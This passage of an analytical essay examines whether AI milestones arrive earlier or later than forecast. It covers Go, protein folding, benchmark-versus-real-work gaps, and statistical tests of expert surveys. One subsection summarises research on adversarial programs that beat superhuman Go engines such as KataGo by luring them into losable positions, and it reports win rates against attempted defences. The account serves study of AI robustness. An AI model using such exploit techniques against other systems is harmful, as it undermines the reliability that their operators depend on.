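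Hofstadter's experience offers a reasonable case for the view that AI milestones now tend to arrive earlier than forecast. He had studied the mechanisms of thought for decades, believed that machines could in principle think, and had no product to sell, yet he expected progress to be far slower than it was. This may be because he assumed that AI would have to reproduce something like the architecture of the mind, which he thought was enormously complex, and left too little room for a simpler method that he hadn't thought of. David Levy made a similar mistake about Go when he assumed that programmers would need strong players to explain their moves.

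Hofstadter thought a chess program would need general intelligence to beat everyone. Because he also assumed that general intelligence was hundreds of years away, his reasoning implied that a machine champion was too. Deep Blue won centuries earlier than that, though thirty years after Simon's deadline.

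## Whether the early milestones were narrower than forecasters meant

Hofstadter expected a chess champion to need general intelligence, but Deep Blue won without it. People who doubt that AI milestones tend to arrive earlier than forecast see the same pattern in Go, protein folding and language. They argue that forecasters chose each task because it seemed to require some broader ability, and that a machine then did the task without that ability. If a forecast was about the broader ability, it is unresolved, and that ability may still arrive later than predicted.

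This argument assumes that the forecaster cared about more than the task. Coulom's "maybe ten years" was a forecast of when a program would beat a top professional without a handicap, and he didn't make it depend on the program understanding Go. The argument also assumes that the machine lacks the broader ability, which is often hard to test. Even where both assumptions hold, the machine still did the task earlier than forecast. Levy's date for Go, for example, was too late partly because he was wrong about what the game requires.

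The argument is stronger when someone specified the broader ability in advance. The 2016 survey did this for Go about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee, by asking when AI would beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. Grace and colleagues told respondents that Lee had probably played 50,000 games in his life, and AlphaGo a hundred million against itself, or 2,000 times as many. The median answer was 17.6 years, or about 2034, so the outcome can't be later than forecast for another seven years. Researchers who had just seen a machine win at Go therefore thought that learning the game as efficiently as a person was still far off.

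### Go programs with blind spots

Researchers found a different weakness in Go programs six years after the match with Lee. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes an attacking program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It plays badly by ordinary standards, but it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring before KataGo detects the danger.

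KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions before each move. The attacker still won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096. Amateurs easily learn to see this threat, and a human expert can carry out the attack without a computer's help.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions like these. The original attacker won none of 400 games against an updated KataGo that could search ahead, but with more training it learned to beat that version too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others, and new attackers beat all three. For one of the other defences, they put a program through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. For the other, they built a program with a different kind of neural network.

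| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of defence | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences did help, since attackers won less often against programs that searched deeply. But the attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat. The 91% attacker used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, rather than a ring.

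No human champion would keep losing to such a weak player, so these programs lack something that strong human players have. But Coulom and Levy forecast when a program would beat the best people, and the best people didn't find these tricks in 2016 or 2017. The attackers could also practise against a copy of their opponent that never learned from its defeats, which no challenger can do in a match. If the milestone required a program without such weaknesses, it had not arrived by May 2024, when Coulom's ten years ran out, and the best-known early milestone in AI would count as late.

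### What AlphaFold 2 left unsolved

"Protein folding", which AlphaFold 2 is often said to have solved, covers several problems. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of a protein chain but doesn't explain how the chain reaches it. Levinthal showed why that is puzzling: the chain has a huge number of possible shapes. Many proteins also change shape as they work, so a single predicted structure can leave out important movements. Proteins mostly act by binding to other molecules, so a biologist may also need to know how two molecules fit together.

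In 2020, the contest's organisers were careful to call the problem solved only for single proteins. AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast was also about structure, because he stated it as a score on the contest's main test, so AlphaFold 2 did what he had forecast even though the other problems remained. IBM's schedule for Blue Gene was for simulating the folding process, which AlphaFold 2 bypasses, so the 2020 result can't show how late IBM was.

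In 2018, AlQuraishi thought that predicting protein structures without related sequences could be 20 years away, or around 2038. Like the survey's question about 50,000 games of Go, this is a stricter milestone with a separate forecast.

### Fluent but unreliable

A chatbot can write fluently and still get its facts wrong. Turing's forecast required only that the machine fool people, and the essay in the 2016 survey had to be accurate only as far as a history teacher would check it.

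Other milestones in the survey, such as answering factual questions better than an expert, did require reliability. A telephone banking system had to handle unusual requests as well as human operators, "without annoying customers more than humans". Alexander counted telephone banking as late and essays as on time. This fits the idea that machines become good at writing before they become reliable, but it is only one comparison, and banks may have had other reasons to keep human operators.

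*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best models as "jagged" because they match experts at many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. This makes it risky to treat success at one hard task as a sign of general ability. A person who can write a good history essay can almost certainly count the people in a photograph or follow a list of instructions. A forecaster who picked the essay as a milestone may have unknowingly relied on that connection, which doesn't hold for machines.

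### Test scores and real work

Most of the forecasts that proved too slow after 2021 were about benchmark scores, so it matters how well those scores reflect ordinary work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, says that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear".

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks there is an enormous difference between how AI performs on benchmarks and on real research tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares two estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time. One converts models' overall benchmark scores into METR time horizons. The other uses data on how AI performs on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark estimate was 33 times the estimate from OpenAI's data and 41 times the estimate from Google's.

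Naam also gives ratios for the most capable models on 1 September 2026. The benchmark estimate for those models was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. These larger ratios are less informative because they compare the best models available anywhere with what two companies were using.

OpenAI's published success rates provide a rough check. Naam's source was OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which appeared three days before his article. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of researchers' tasks in two length groups that agents completed without help. The check assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length, and that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and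 5.7 hours. In October, agents completed 46% of the shorter tasks, for odds of 0.46 ÷ 0.54 = 0.85, and 35% of the longer ones, for odds of 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.54. Each doubling therefore multiplied the odds by about 0.63. Extending that pattern gives the task lengths at which agents would succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

| OpenAI's agents, working without help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
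| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. The calculation also supports his claim that the 80% figure has grown slowly. But the task length at 50% success doubled about every five months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures because they extend a pattern from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. During the year, OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, which could account for some of the improvement.

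Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, is consistent with Naam's view. Google found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that people were still involved and the work as a whole had not sped up significantly.

One reply to Naam is that the two estimates measure human time differently. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee might finish it much faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher, a task that METR counts as two hours might count as half an hour in OpenAI's estimates.

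Another reply is that some of the researchers' tasks may have been impossible, perhaps because the idea they wanted to test didn't work. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, repeating the October calculation for the rest would raise the 80% length from 16 minutes to a little over half an hour, halving the gap.

The benchmark figure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that errors in the human times could make METR's horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizons are too long by that much, and impossible tasks account for another factor of two, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about sevenfold. But the error could equally make the gap larger. METR also left out people's failed attempts when it timed the tasks, and including them would lengthen AI's horizons by 28% to 47%.

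Success without help is also a strict standard for everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Counting those successes would more than double the success rate for tasks of that length. Researchers may also step in to save time on a task that the agent would have finished anyway, which doesn't happen in a benchmark test.

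These replies probably don't remove the whole gap. There is good reason to expect one, because companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can check. METR added tasks that depend more on judgment for its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

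Agents' success rates also vary widely across real work tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). METR expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a 33-fold gap is consistent with its account of what it measures. The gap is, however, evidence against treating the software horizon as a measure of all work.

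Cotra and the LEAP panel were forecasting METR's measure, so Naam's figures don't change how far off their forecasts were. The figures matter more for *AI 2027*, which tried to forecast the automation of real research. Naam found that the scenario's task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. On this measure AI is far behind the scenario, even though the AI companies' revenue is ahead of it.

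### Changing the criteria afterwards

For any task a machine has done, someone can name a harder one that it hasn't. If critics can substitute the harder task after the machine succeeds, no outcome will ever count as early. The table makes this kind of substitution for seven forecasts that AI beat. It uses the pooled medians for the 2016 survey questions.

| Forecast | Forecast date | Wording met | Stricter reading | Stricter reading met |
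|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coulom: "maybe ten years" until a win at Go without a handicap | 2024 | 2016 | No blind spots that weak players can exploit | Not by May 2024 |
| AlQuraishi: average protein score of about 85, if the pace continued | 2022 | 2020 | Explaining how proteins fold and move | Not yet |
| 2016 survey: Python code for "simple algorithms like quicksort" | 2024 | 2021 | Working out an algorithm absent from the training data | No agreed date |
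| 2016 survey: essay that would "receive high grades" | 2026 | 2022 or 2023 | Facts that readers can trust without checking | No agreed date |
| 2016 survey: open-ended answers "better than an expert" | 2026 | 2022, as Alexander graded it | Finding the answers on the internet | After 2022 |
| Tournament experts: Olympiad gold | 2030 | 2025 | Solving a major open problem | 2026 |
| 2024 survey: a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | 2054 | 2026 | Choosing the question as well | No agreed date |

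All seven milestones came early by the dates in the "wording met" column. Under the stricter readings, only Olympiad gold certainly came early, the Go and protein milestones came late, and the other four are open to dispute.

Most of the stricter readings weren't part of the forecasts, so they shouldn't affect the count. The exceptions are the Python and open-ended question milestones, where the stricter reading comes from the survey's description of the task. By the terms forecasters agreed to in advance, five of the seven milestones were clearly early and two are doubtful.

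Alexander graded six milestones from the 2016 survey as early and six as late, and a similar check casts more doubt on his grading. His early six include Python and the open-ended questions. He graded speech transcription and the filmed scene inconsistently. The question about explaining moves covered any computer game that a machine can play well, and it is doubtful that ChatGPT could do that in 2022. Only the milestone for questions with no settled answer would clearly still count as early, because the survey asked simply for "good answers". A strict grader could therefore count one early milestone instead of six, and still count six late ones. But Alexander's median for all six early milestones was 2026, so any that AI actually reached in 2024 or 2025 would still be early, by one or two years instead of four or five.

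People also change the criteria to rescue forecasts that have failed. Hinton did this in 2025 when he said his remark about radiologists had been only about image analysis. Vague wording makes this easier. OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It didn't specify how often the system had to succeed. The next month, OpenAI's agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, so a stricter judge could have said the goal was still some way off.

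The argument that the early milestones were too narrow is weakest in mathematics. In July 2025, Litt pointed out how narrow the Olympiad result was by distinguishing contest problems from research, before anyone knew how long the harder task would take. AI solved a Millennium problem fourteen months later. The researchers who forecast 2054 had been asked about a problem of that difficulty, so they can't have meant something harder.

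The 2016 survey includes an even more demanding milestone, with a pooled median of 2059. AI would have to prove theorems good enough for top journals "routinely and autonomously", and come up with the theorems itself. There is a strong case that AI meets the "routinely" condition, because it had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. It does make mistakes, and The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. But the milestone doesn't require every proof to be right the first time, and many of OpenAI's results came with versions that a computer can check. Coming up with the theorems is the harder condition, since people had posed many of the famous problems AI solved. A grader who thinks AI has met that condition too would record a signed error of −33 years.

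## How to tell a directional bias from noise

A single error, even one of −33 years, isn't enough to show a bias. That takes a group of forecasts and a way to judge whether their errors lean in one direction by more than luck would explain.

### The calculation

A grader first chooses the forecasts without knowing how they turned out, and then finds each signed error. The next step is to compare the average error with the scatter. If *s* is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, then the average of *n* independent errors varies by chance by about

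standard error = *s* ÷ √*n*

If forecasts are unbiased, their average error will fall more than two standard errors from zero only about one time in twenty, so statisticians usually treat such a result as a sign of bias.

For the five milestones that ChatGPT reached in 2022, the average error against that year's survey was −6.7 years, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The standard error is therefore 2.6 ÷ √5, or about 1.2, which puts the average almost six standard errors from zero. An average that far from zero would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

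But the result shows very little, because the formula works only if the grader picks milestones without regard to their outcomes and the errors are independent. These five milestones were listed because they had already happened, at a time when none of the survey's milestones could yet be late, and a single program reached all of them.

Surveys solve part of the selection problem because the organisers choose the milestones in advance, but their choice can still favour early or late outcomes. Cotra says on Planned Obsolescence that she chose the milestones for her 2026 forecasts partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Forecasts for a list like hers may show a bias that doesn't exist in forecasts of messier tasks.

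The formula also gives the number of milestones a test needs. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of five years and the bias is two years, the standard error has to be one year or less to distinguish the bias from noise. That requires at least 25 independent milestones.

### Censoring in the 2022 survey

When some milestones haven't arrived yet, nobody can compute the average error. A sign test avoids this problem because it uses only the direction of each error. Without a bias, a milestone is as likely to come before its median forecast date as after it, so the test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the real one.

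Alexander counted nine early milestones and no late ones for the 2022 survey. No median date had passed when he graded them in early 2023, so no milestone could have counted as late. If forecasters had expected far too much progress and only one milestone had arrived, the split would still have been one early and none late. The sign test is therefore worthless here, even though the chance of nine heads in nine tosses is only (½)⁹, or 1 in 512.

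The number of early arrivals is still informative if we compare it with the number that respondents expected. Eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. If all 32 milestones had independent 10% chances of doing this, the probability of eight or more would be

Σ C(32, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(32 − *k*), for *k* from 8 to 32, ≈ 0.012

This is much better evidence than the 1 in 512, although it sounds weaker. It still depends on which milestones you count. Three of the nine had happened before the survey opened, so those three test respondents' knowledge, or their reading of the question, more than their ability to forecast. Leaving them out gives five or six surprises among 29 milestones, depending on whether the ninth milestone was one of the three. The probability rises to 16% with five surprises, or 6% with six.

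But 10% is probably too high. Alexander graded the survey about half a year after it closed, and respondents presumably gave most of these milestones much less than a 10% chance of arriving that soon. If the true figure was 2% each, the probability of five or more of the 29 arriving that soon would be about 1 in 4,000. The survey didn't ask about such short periods, so the right figure is unknown.

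Cotra's forecasts for 2026 have the same problem on a smaller scale. In January she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. She therefore expected AI to do 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 of the ten. She checked progress in mid-August, when AI could already have done some of the tasks but couldn't yet have failed any, because the deadline hadn't passed.

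AI had clearly done two of them, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems got perfect scores. She thought it could probably make a simple story game too, and that it had met her prediction about a publishable mathematics paper "in spirit". She had the impression that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But if the chance of success was steady through the year, her probabilities implied about 3.8 successes by mid-August, close to the three or four she found.

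### Milestones that share a cause

The 0.012 also assumes that the milestones were independent, but ChatGPT alone reached five of them. To allow for shared causes, we can split the noise in each signed error into two parts:

*e* = *b* + *c* + *u*

As before, *b* is the bias. The new term *c* is the effect of events that move every milestone in the survey, such as the rise of language models, and *u* is luck that affects only one milestone. If *c* accounts for a share *ρ* of the variance in the noise, then any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, and *n* milestones are worth only as much as

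*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 32 milestones and *ρ* = 0.3, this is 32 ÷ 10.3, or about 3. With *ρ* = 0.1 it is about 8, and with *ρ* = 0.05 it is between 12 and 13.

Adding more milestones hardly helps, because the effective number of independent milestones can never exceed 1 ÷ *ρ*. At *ρ* = 0.3, a thousand milestones would be worth just over three independent ones. If the errors have a standard deviation of five years, the standard error for 32 milestones at that *ρ* is 2.8 years, and a bias would have to be nearly six years before it could be told from noise.

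Nobody has measured *ρ* for these surveys, and the right value probably differs between pairs of milestones. Writing essays depends on much the same advances as answering questions, while doing laundry depends on largely different ones. A more basic difficulty with *c* than its size is that a bias and a shared surprise look the same within one survey, because both move all the errors in the same direction. Only forecasts from other periods, with different surprises, can separate them. The rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016 don't provide many such periods, because the same boom in language models affected all of them.

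### Two tests of the 2016 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* deals with censoring by comparing the number of milestones AI had reached by 1 January 2022 with the number respondents had expected by then. For each milestone, Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the 2016 answers to get the probability that it would arrive by that date. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which each milestone arrived at random with that probability. An average of 3.92 milestones arrived per simulation, and 95% of the simulations gave between one and seven.

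Zhang and colleagues counted two milestones that had been reached. Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, and DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human benchmark for Atari games in 2020. Two is fewer than respondents expected but well within the range. Their own 2019 survey had a similar result, with 1.65 milestones expected and one reached.

A range of one to seven is so wide that the test could have detected only a large bias. The range should be even wider, because the computer generated each milestone's outcome separately, which left out any shared causes.

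Zhang and colleagues' count of two is also open to dispute. Alexander counts four milestones as reached by the end of 2021: poker, Python code, grouping unfamiliar objects and showing a filmed scene from a new angle. Only poker is on both lists, since Alexander didn't count Zhang and colleagues' other milestone, Atari, as met. Adding Python and the grouping task to their two would give four, almost exactly the number expected, and there would no longer be a hint of lateness.

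Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tests the direction of the errors in another way. Moving all the forecast dates earlier or later can reveal a bias if the Brier score improves. Levermore multiplied or divided every waiting time by the same number and scored the results against the milestones he thought AI had reached by February 2023.

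| Change to the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Waits 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Waits 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| Waits divided by 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Waits divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

The original dates did best, as one would expect if the forecasts had no bias. They also did much better than shuffled dates, so respondents knew something about which milestones would come first.

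The method is rough, however, because Levermore rounded each chance down to one of the figures respondents had given. A milestone counted as 50% likely if its median date fell within 5.5 years and as 10% likely if it fell just outside. Five of the 32 milestones had medians of 5 or 5.5 years. Multiplying these by 1.2 pushed all five past the cut-off, so part of the change in the score comes from where he set the cut-off.

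Levermore's verdicts also affected the score. His first version gave the original dates a score of 0.19. Two days later he changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining a game's moves, which raised the score to 0.21 but left the number of milestones reached at ten.

One teacher's marking of a history essay could have changed the direction in which the forecasts seemed to lean. Levermore found no good evidence that AI had written a history essay worth high grades, and a reader who had a teacher mark ChatGPT's essay on whaling reported a grade of 5 out of 9. In the first version, waits 1.5 times as long scored slightly better than waits divided by 1.5 (0.26 against 0.27, where lower is better). Counting the essay milestone as met would have reversed the order, to 0.28 against 0.27, though the original dates would still have scored best.

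### The milestones due by mid-2026

A fairer test became possible in the summer of 2026, ten years after the first survey. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that respondents who named a year for each probability gave 28 of the 32 milestones a median date within ten years, with 15 of those medians at exactly ten years. All 28 dates have now passed, so each milestone could have come early or late.

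The table shows the 18 milestones for which there is reasonable evidence. The dates up to 2023 are mostly Alexander's, and "after February 2023" means that neither he nor Levermore thought AI had reached the milestone when they graded the survey.

| Milestone | Median date | Reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | Mid-2026 | 2021 | Early |
| Filmed scene from a new angle | Mid-2026 | 2021 | Early |
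| Transcribing speech | Mid-2026 | 2022 | Early |
| Open-ended factual questions | Mid-2026 | 2022 | Early |
| Questions with no settled answer | Mid-2026 | 2022 | Early |
| High-school history essay | Mid-2023 | 2022 or early 2023 | Early |
| Beating the fastest runners over 5 km | Mid-2026 | April 2026 | Early, by weeks |
| Poker | Mid-2019 | July 2019 | On time |
| Grouping unfamiliar objects | Late 2020 | 2021 | Late, by months |
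| Simple factual questions | Mid-2021 | 2022 | Late |
| Sorting long lists of numbers | Mid-2021 | 2022 | Late |
| Telephone banking | Mid-2022 | After February 2023 | Late |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | Mid-2021 | After February 2023 | Late |
| Angry Birds | Mid-2020 | After February 2023 | Late |
| Folding laundry | Late 2021 | 2026 at the earliest | Late |
| All Atari games | Mid-2026 | 2020, or after February 2023 | Disputed |
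| Explaining a game's moves | Mid-2026 | 2022, or later | Disputed |
| StarCraft | Mid-2021 | 2019, or after February 2023 | Disputed |

The **race** milestone has probably been met. On 19 April 2026, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds (Associated Press, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*, 2026). The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. The robot found its own way around the course, while a remotely controlled one finished even faster (The Next Web, *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record*, 2026). At the winner's average pace, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, which is faster than anyone has run it. The survey asked only whether a robot could win such a race.

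The laundry-folding milestone is late under any interpretation. It requires a robot to fold as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee. Heise online's *Dyna-robot folds laundry by itself* (2026) reports that a robot from the US company Dyna Robotics folded clothes without help at a trade show in January 2026, but often needed up to five tries to grab a corner. In September 2026, an article on interest.co.nz still described folding as a challenge because clothes vary so much in shape, material and creasing.

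Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026) is the best evidence that robots have now met the standard. It reports that the company XYZ cut its robot's folding time from about 50 seconds to 25, with a 96% success rate. But in December, DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026) still treated a single folded towel as news. Even if XYZ's robot counts, the signed error is almost +5 years.

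AI may be later than forecast at Angry Birds partly because few people have tried. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that academic groups, which have less computing power than companies, had won the game's AI competition in most years. But the organisers thought the task might be beyond current methods anyway.

How the disputed cases should be classified depends on how strictly one reads the survey. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on StarCraft's European server in 2019, but it didn't beat the best players. A reader of Levermore's analysis found that ChatGPT explained its chess moves well until it began making impossible ones.

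If we exclude the disputed cases, seven milestones came early, seven came late, and poker came about when forecast, so the median signed error is about zero. We can calculate the median without knowing when Angry Birds and telephone banking will be achieved, but we would need those dates to calculate the mean.

The other ten milestones are harder to grade. Translation was due in 2023, recognising an object from a single picture in 2024, and beating the best Go players with only as much practice as they have had by about the end of 2024. Seven more were due in mid-2026:

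- translating a new language learned from subtitled films
- reading aloud as well as a voice actor
- playing an unfamiliar computer game after ten minutes' practice
- assembling any Lego set
- composing a Top 40 song
- imitating a Taylor Swift song
- working out the physical laws of a virtual world

Both judges thought AI had reached none of the ten milestones by February 2023. Progress since then doesn't always match the survey's terms. For example, Cotra reports that Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June 2026, without special training for the game. A ten-year-old might take about as long, but the result doesn't show how well Fable would play a randomly chosen game after ten minutes.

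The next table shows how much the uncertain cases affect the result. The last column gives the probability of a split at least as uneven, in either direction, if the milestones were independent and the forecasts had no bias.

| Treatment of uncertain cases | Early | Late | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Leave them out, but allow a year for feasibility | 9 | 5 | 42% |
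| Count all ten ungraded milestones as early | 17 | 7 | 6% |
| Count all ten as late | 7 | 17 | 6% |
| Count all ten and the disputed three as early | 20 | 7 | 2% |
| Count all ten and the disputed three as late | 7 | 20 | 2% |

The second row treats each milestone as feasible up to a year before AI reached it. Poker and the grouping task then count as early, and telephone banking is undecided because the judges graded the survey less than a year after that task's median date.

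Several of the ten were probably reached in time, since AI has become much better at translation, speech and music since 2023. That would shift the count towards early outcomes, but even if all ten were early, the split would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence would be much weaker if the milestones share causes. With a correlation of *ρ* = 0.3 between them, 27 milestones provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and three independent milestones would all be early or all be late a quarter of the time if the two outcomes were equally likely.

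This result counts against the idea that the 2016 forecasts were far too late or far too early for most of the tasks these researchers expected within ten years. The test is too weak to detect a moderate bias, so the forecasts may still have had one.

The four milestones left out of the sign test could change its result. Their median forecast dates were 2036 for translating a newly discovered language, 2046 for a bestseller, 2051 for the Putnam mathematics competition and 2066 for publishable theorems. None of them can be late yet, so including them would repeat the problem with the 2022 survey. But leaving out the most distant dates skews the count slightly towards late outcomes.

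The two mathematical milestones are the survey's best evidence that milestones arrive earlier than forecast. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years gave each a 5% chance of happening within ten years. AI systems that get perfect scores at the Olympiad can almost certainly match the best Putnam entrants, and there is a strong case that AI has met the theorem milestone too. Both milestones depend on AI becoming good at mathematics, so the implied chance of both was probably closer to 1 in 20 than to the 1 in 400 (0.05 × 0.05) it would have been if they were independent.

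### How the wording moves the dates

The test of the 28 milestones uses only answers from respondents who named years. The other respondents gave the probability of reaching a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. If the median answer in years is ten, the probability given for ten years should be 50%.

The two forms of the question often gave inconsistent answers. Of the 15 milestones with a median date exactly ten years away, only five had a 50% chance within ten years when respondents gave probabilities instead of dates. Seven had lower chances, such as 27.5% for a Top 40 song, and three had higher ones. The gap was larger for milestones that respondents thought were close. Respondents who gave dates thought nine of the 32 milestones were 90% likely within ten years, but those who gave probabilities gave the same nine an average chance of only 57%.

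Respondents who named years may have preferred round numbers, which would explain why so many medians were exactly ten years. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which form gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. This cut the number of milestones with median dates within ten years from 28 to 20.

The averaging also changes whether some milestones count as early or late. The milestone for simple factual questions goes from late to early because its median moves from 2021 to 2023. The Go milestone goes from overdue to not due until about 2034. Of the 20 milestones, eight clearly came early and four late, compared with seven and seven before. The outcomes are the same, and an 8–4 split could still easily be due to chance, but someone who looked only at the averaged dates would see a lean towards early arrivals.

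Statistical choices can affect how early a milestone appears as much as the question does. In the raw answers, the median date for beating professionals at all Atari games was mid-2026. Grace and colleagues' method gives early 2025, and the method in *Forecasting AI Progress* gives late 2033. If Agent57 met the milestone in March 2020, it was about five, six or thirteen years early, depending on the method.

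The effects of question framing are larger for distant forecasts. In the 2016 survey, respondents who named years gave an even chance of machines doing every task better than people within 40 years, but those who gave probabilities put the chance within 40 years at 30%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the same problem in the 2023 survey. People who named years expected AI to be able to do all occupations in 70 years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance within 50 years at 10%. Adamczewski's preferred summary, which combines the questions about tasks and occupations, has a median of 2073, compared with the widely reported 2047 for tasks alone. The signed error for human-level AI could therefore differ by 26 years depending on which median is used, even if everyone agreed on the day it arrived.

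How a survey asks for forecasts can determine whether they look too late or too early. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents either to give probabilities or to name years for AI milestones. If we add up the chances for all 32 milestones, the group that gave probabilities expected AI to reach about 13 by mid-2026. The group that named years expected about 18, if we draw straight lines between the dates they gave. The evidence in the table is enough to count 11, but the true number is probably higher because so many milestones remain ungraded. If it is 15 or 16, AI has moved faster than the first group expected and more slowly than the second group expected.

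## Why capability forecasts can err early while project schedules err late

People's forecasts for their own projects and outsiders' forecasts about AI have recently missed in opposite directions. Students hand in their theses later than they predict, and driverless cars have missed one date after another, while AI has reached many test scores years before most forecasters expected. Survey wording can move a forecast date by years, but it doesn't explain this difference. The reason may be who makes the forecast, how many ways there are to succeed, how fast a field's resources grow, or what counts as finishing.

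### Planners and observers

The best-known evidence that outsiders err in the opposite direction from planners comes from the last of the 1994 experiments by Buehler and colleagues. They asked 123 students to predict when another student would finish the hour-long computer exercise from the previous experiment. Each observer learned one student's deadline, one or two weeks away, and the date that student had predicted. Some observers also read what the student had been thinking when making that prediction, some read when the student usually finished such work, and some read both.

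| Who made the prediction | Average prediction | Average outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The students doing the exercise | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | +1.3 days |
| Observers who read the student's thoughts | 8.0 days | 6.8 days | −1.2 days |
| Observers who read the student's record | 8.8 days | 6.8 days | −2.0 days |
| Observers who read both | 8.7 days | 6.8 days | −1.9 days |

The students finished later than they had predicted but earlier than the observers had predicted. In their written reasoning, 48% of the observers mentioned the student's past work, compared with 2% of the students. But knowing about past work can't fully explain why the observers predicted too late a finish, because observers who saw only the student's thoughts made the same error. More than half of those observers wrote about problems that might come up, compared with a tenth of the students.

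The observers were no more accurate than the students. Their predictions were off by 2.7 days on average and the students' by 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The observers may also have relied on a rule of thumb that people finish shortly before a deadline. They predicted 5.1 days when the student had one week and 11.7 days when the student had two. The rule is sensible, since students in a classroom survey said they finished about three quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline. But AI has no deadline for writing a bestseller, so people forecasting that milestone can't use the same rule.

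Later studies have had mixed results. *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration* (Roy, Christenfeld and Jones, 2012) lists five studies that compared people's predictions for their own tasks with observers' predictions. Two of them, including the one by Buehler and colleagues, found that observers tended to predict later dates. The other three found no difference in bias, and in one of those, on software development, the people who were going to do the work predicted more accurately than outsiders.

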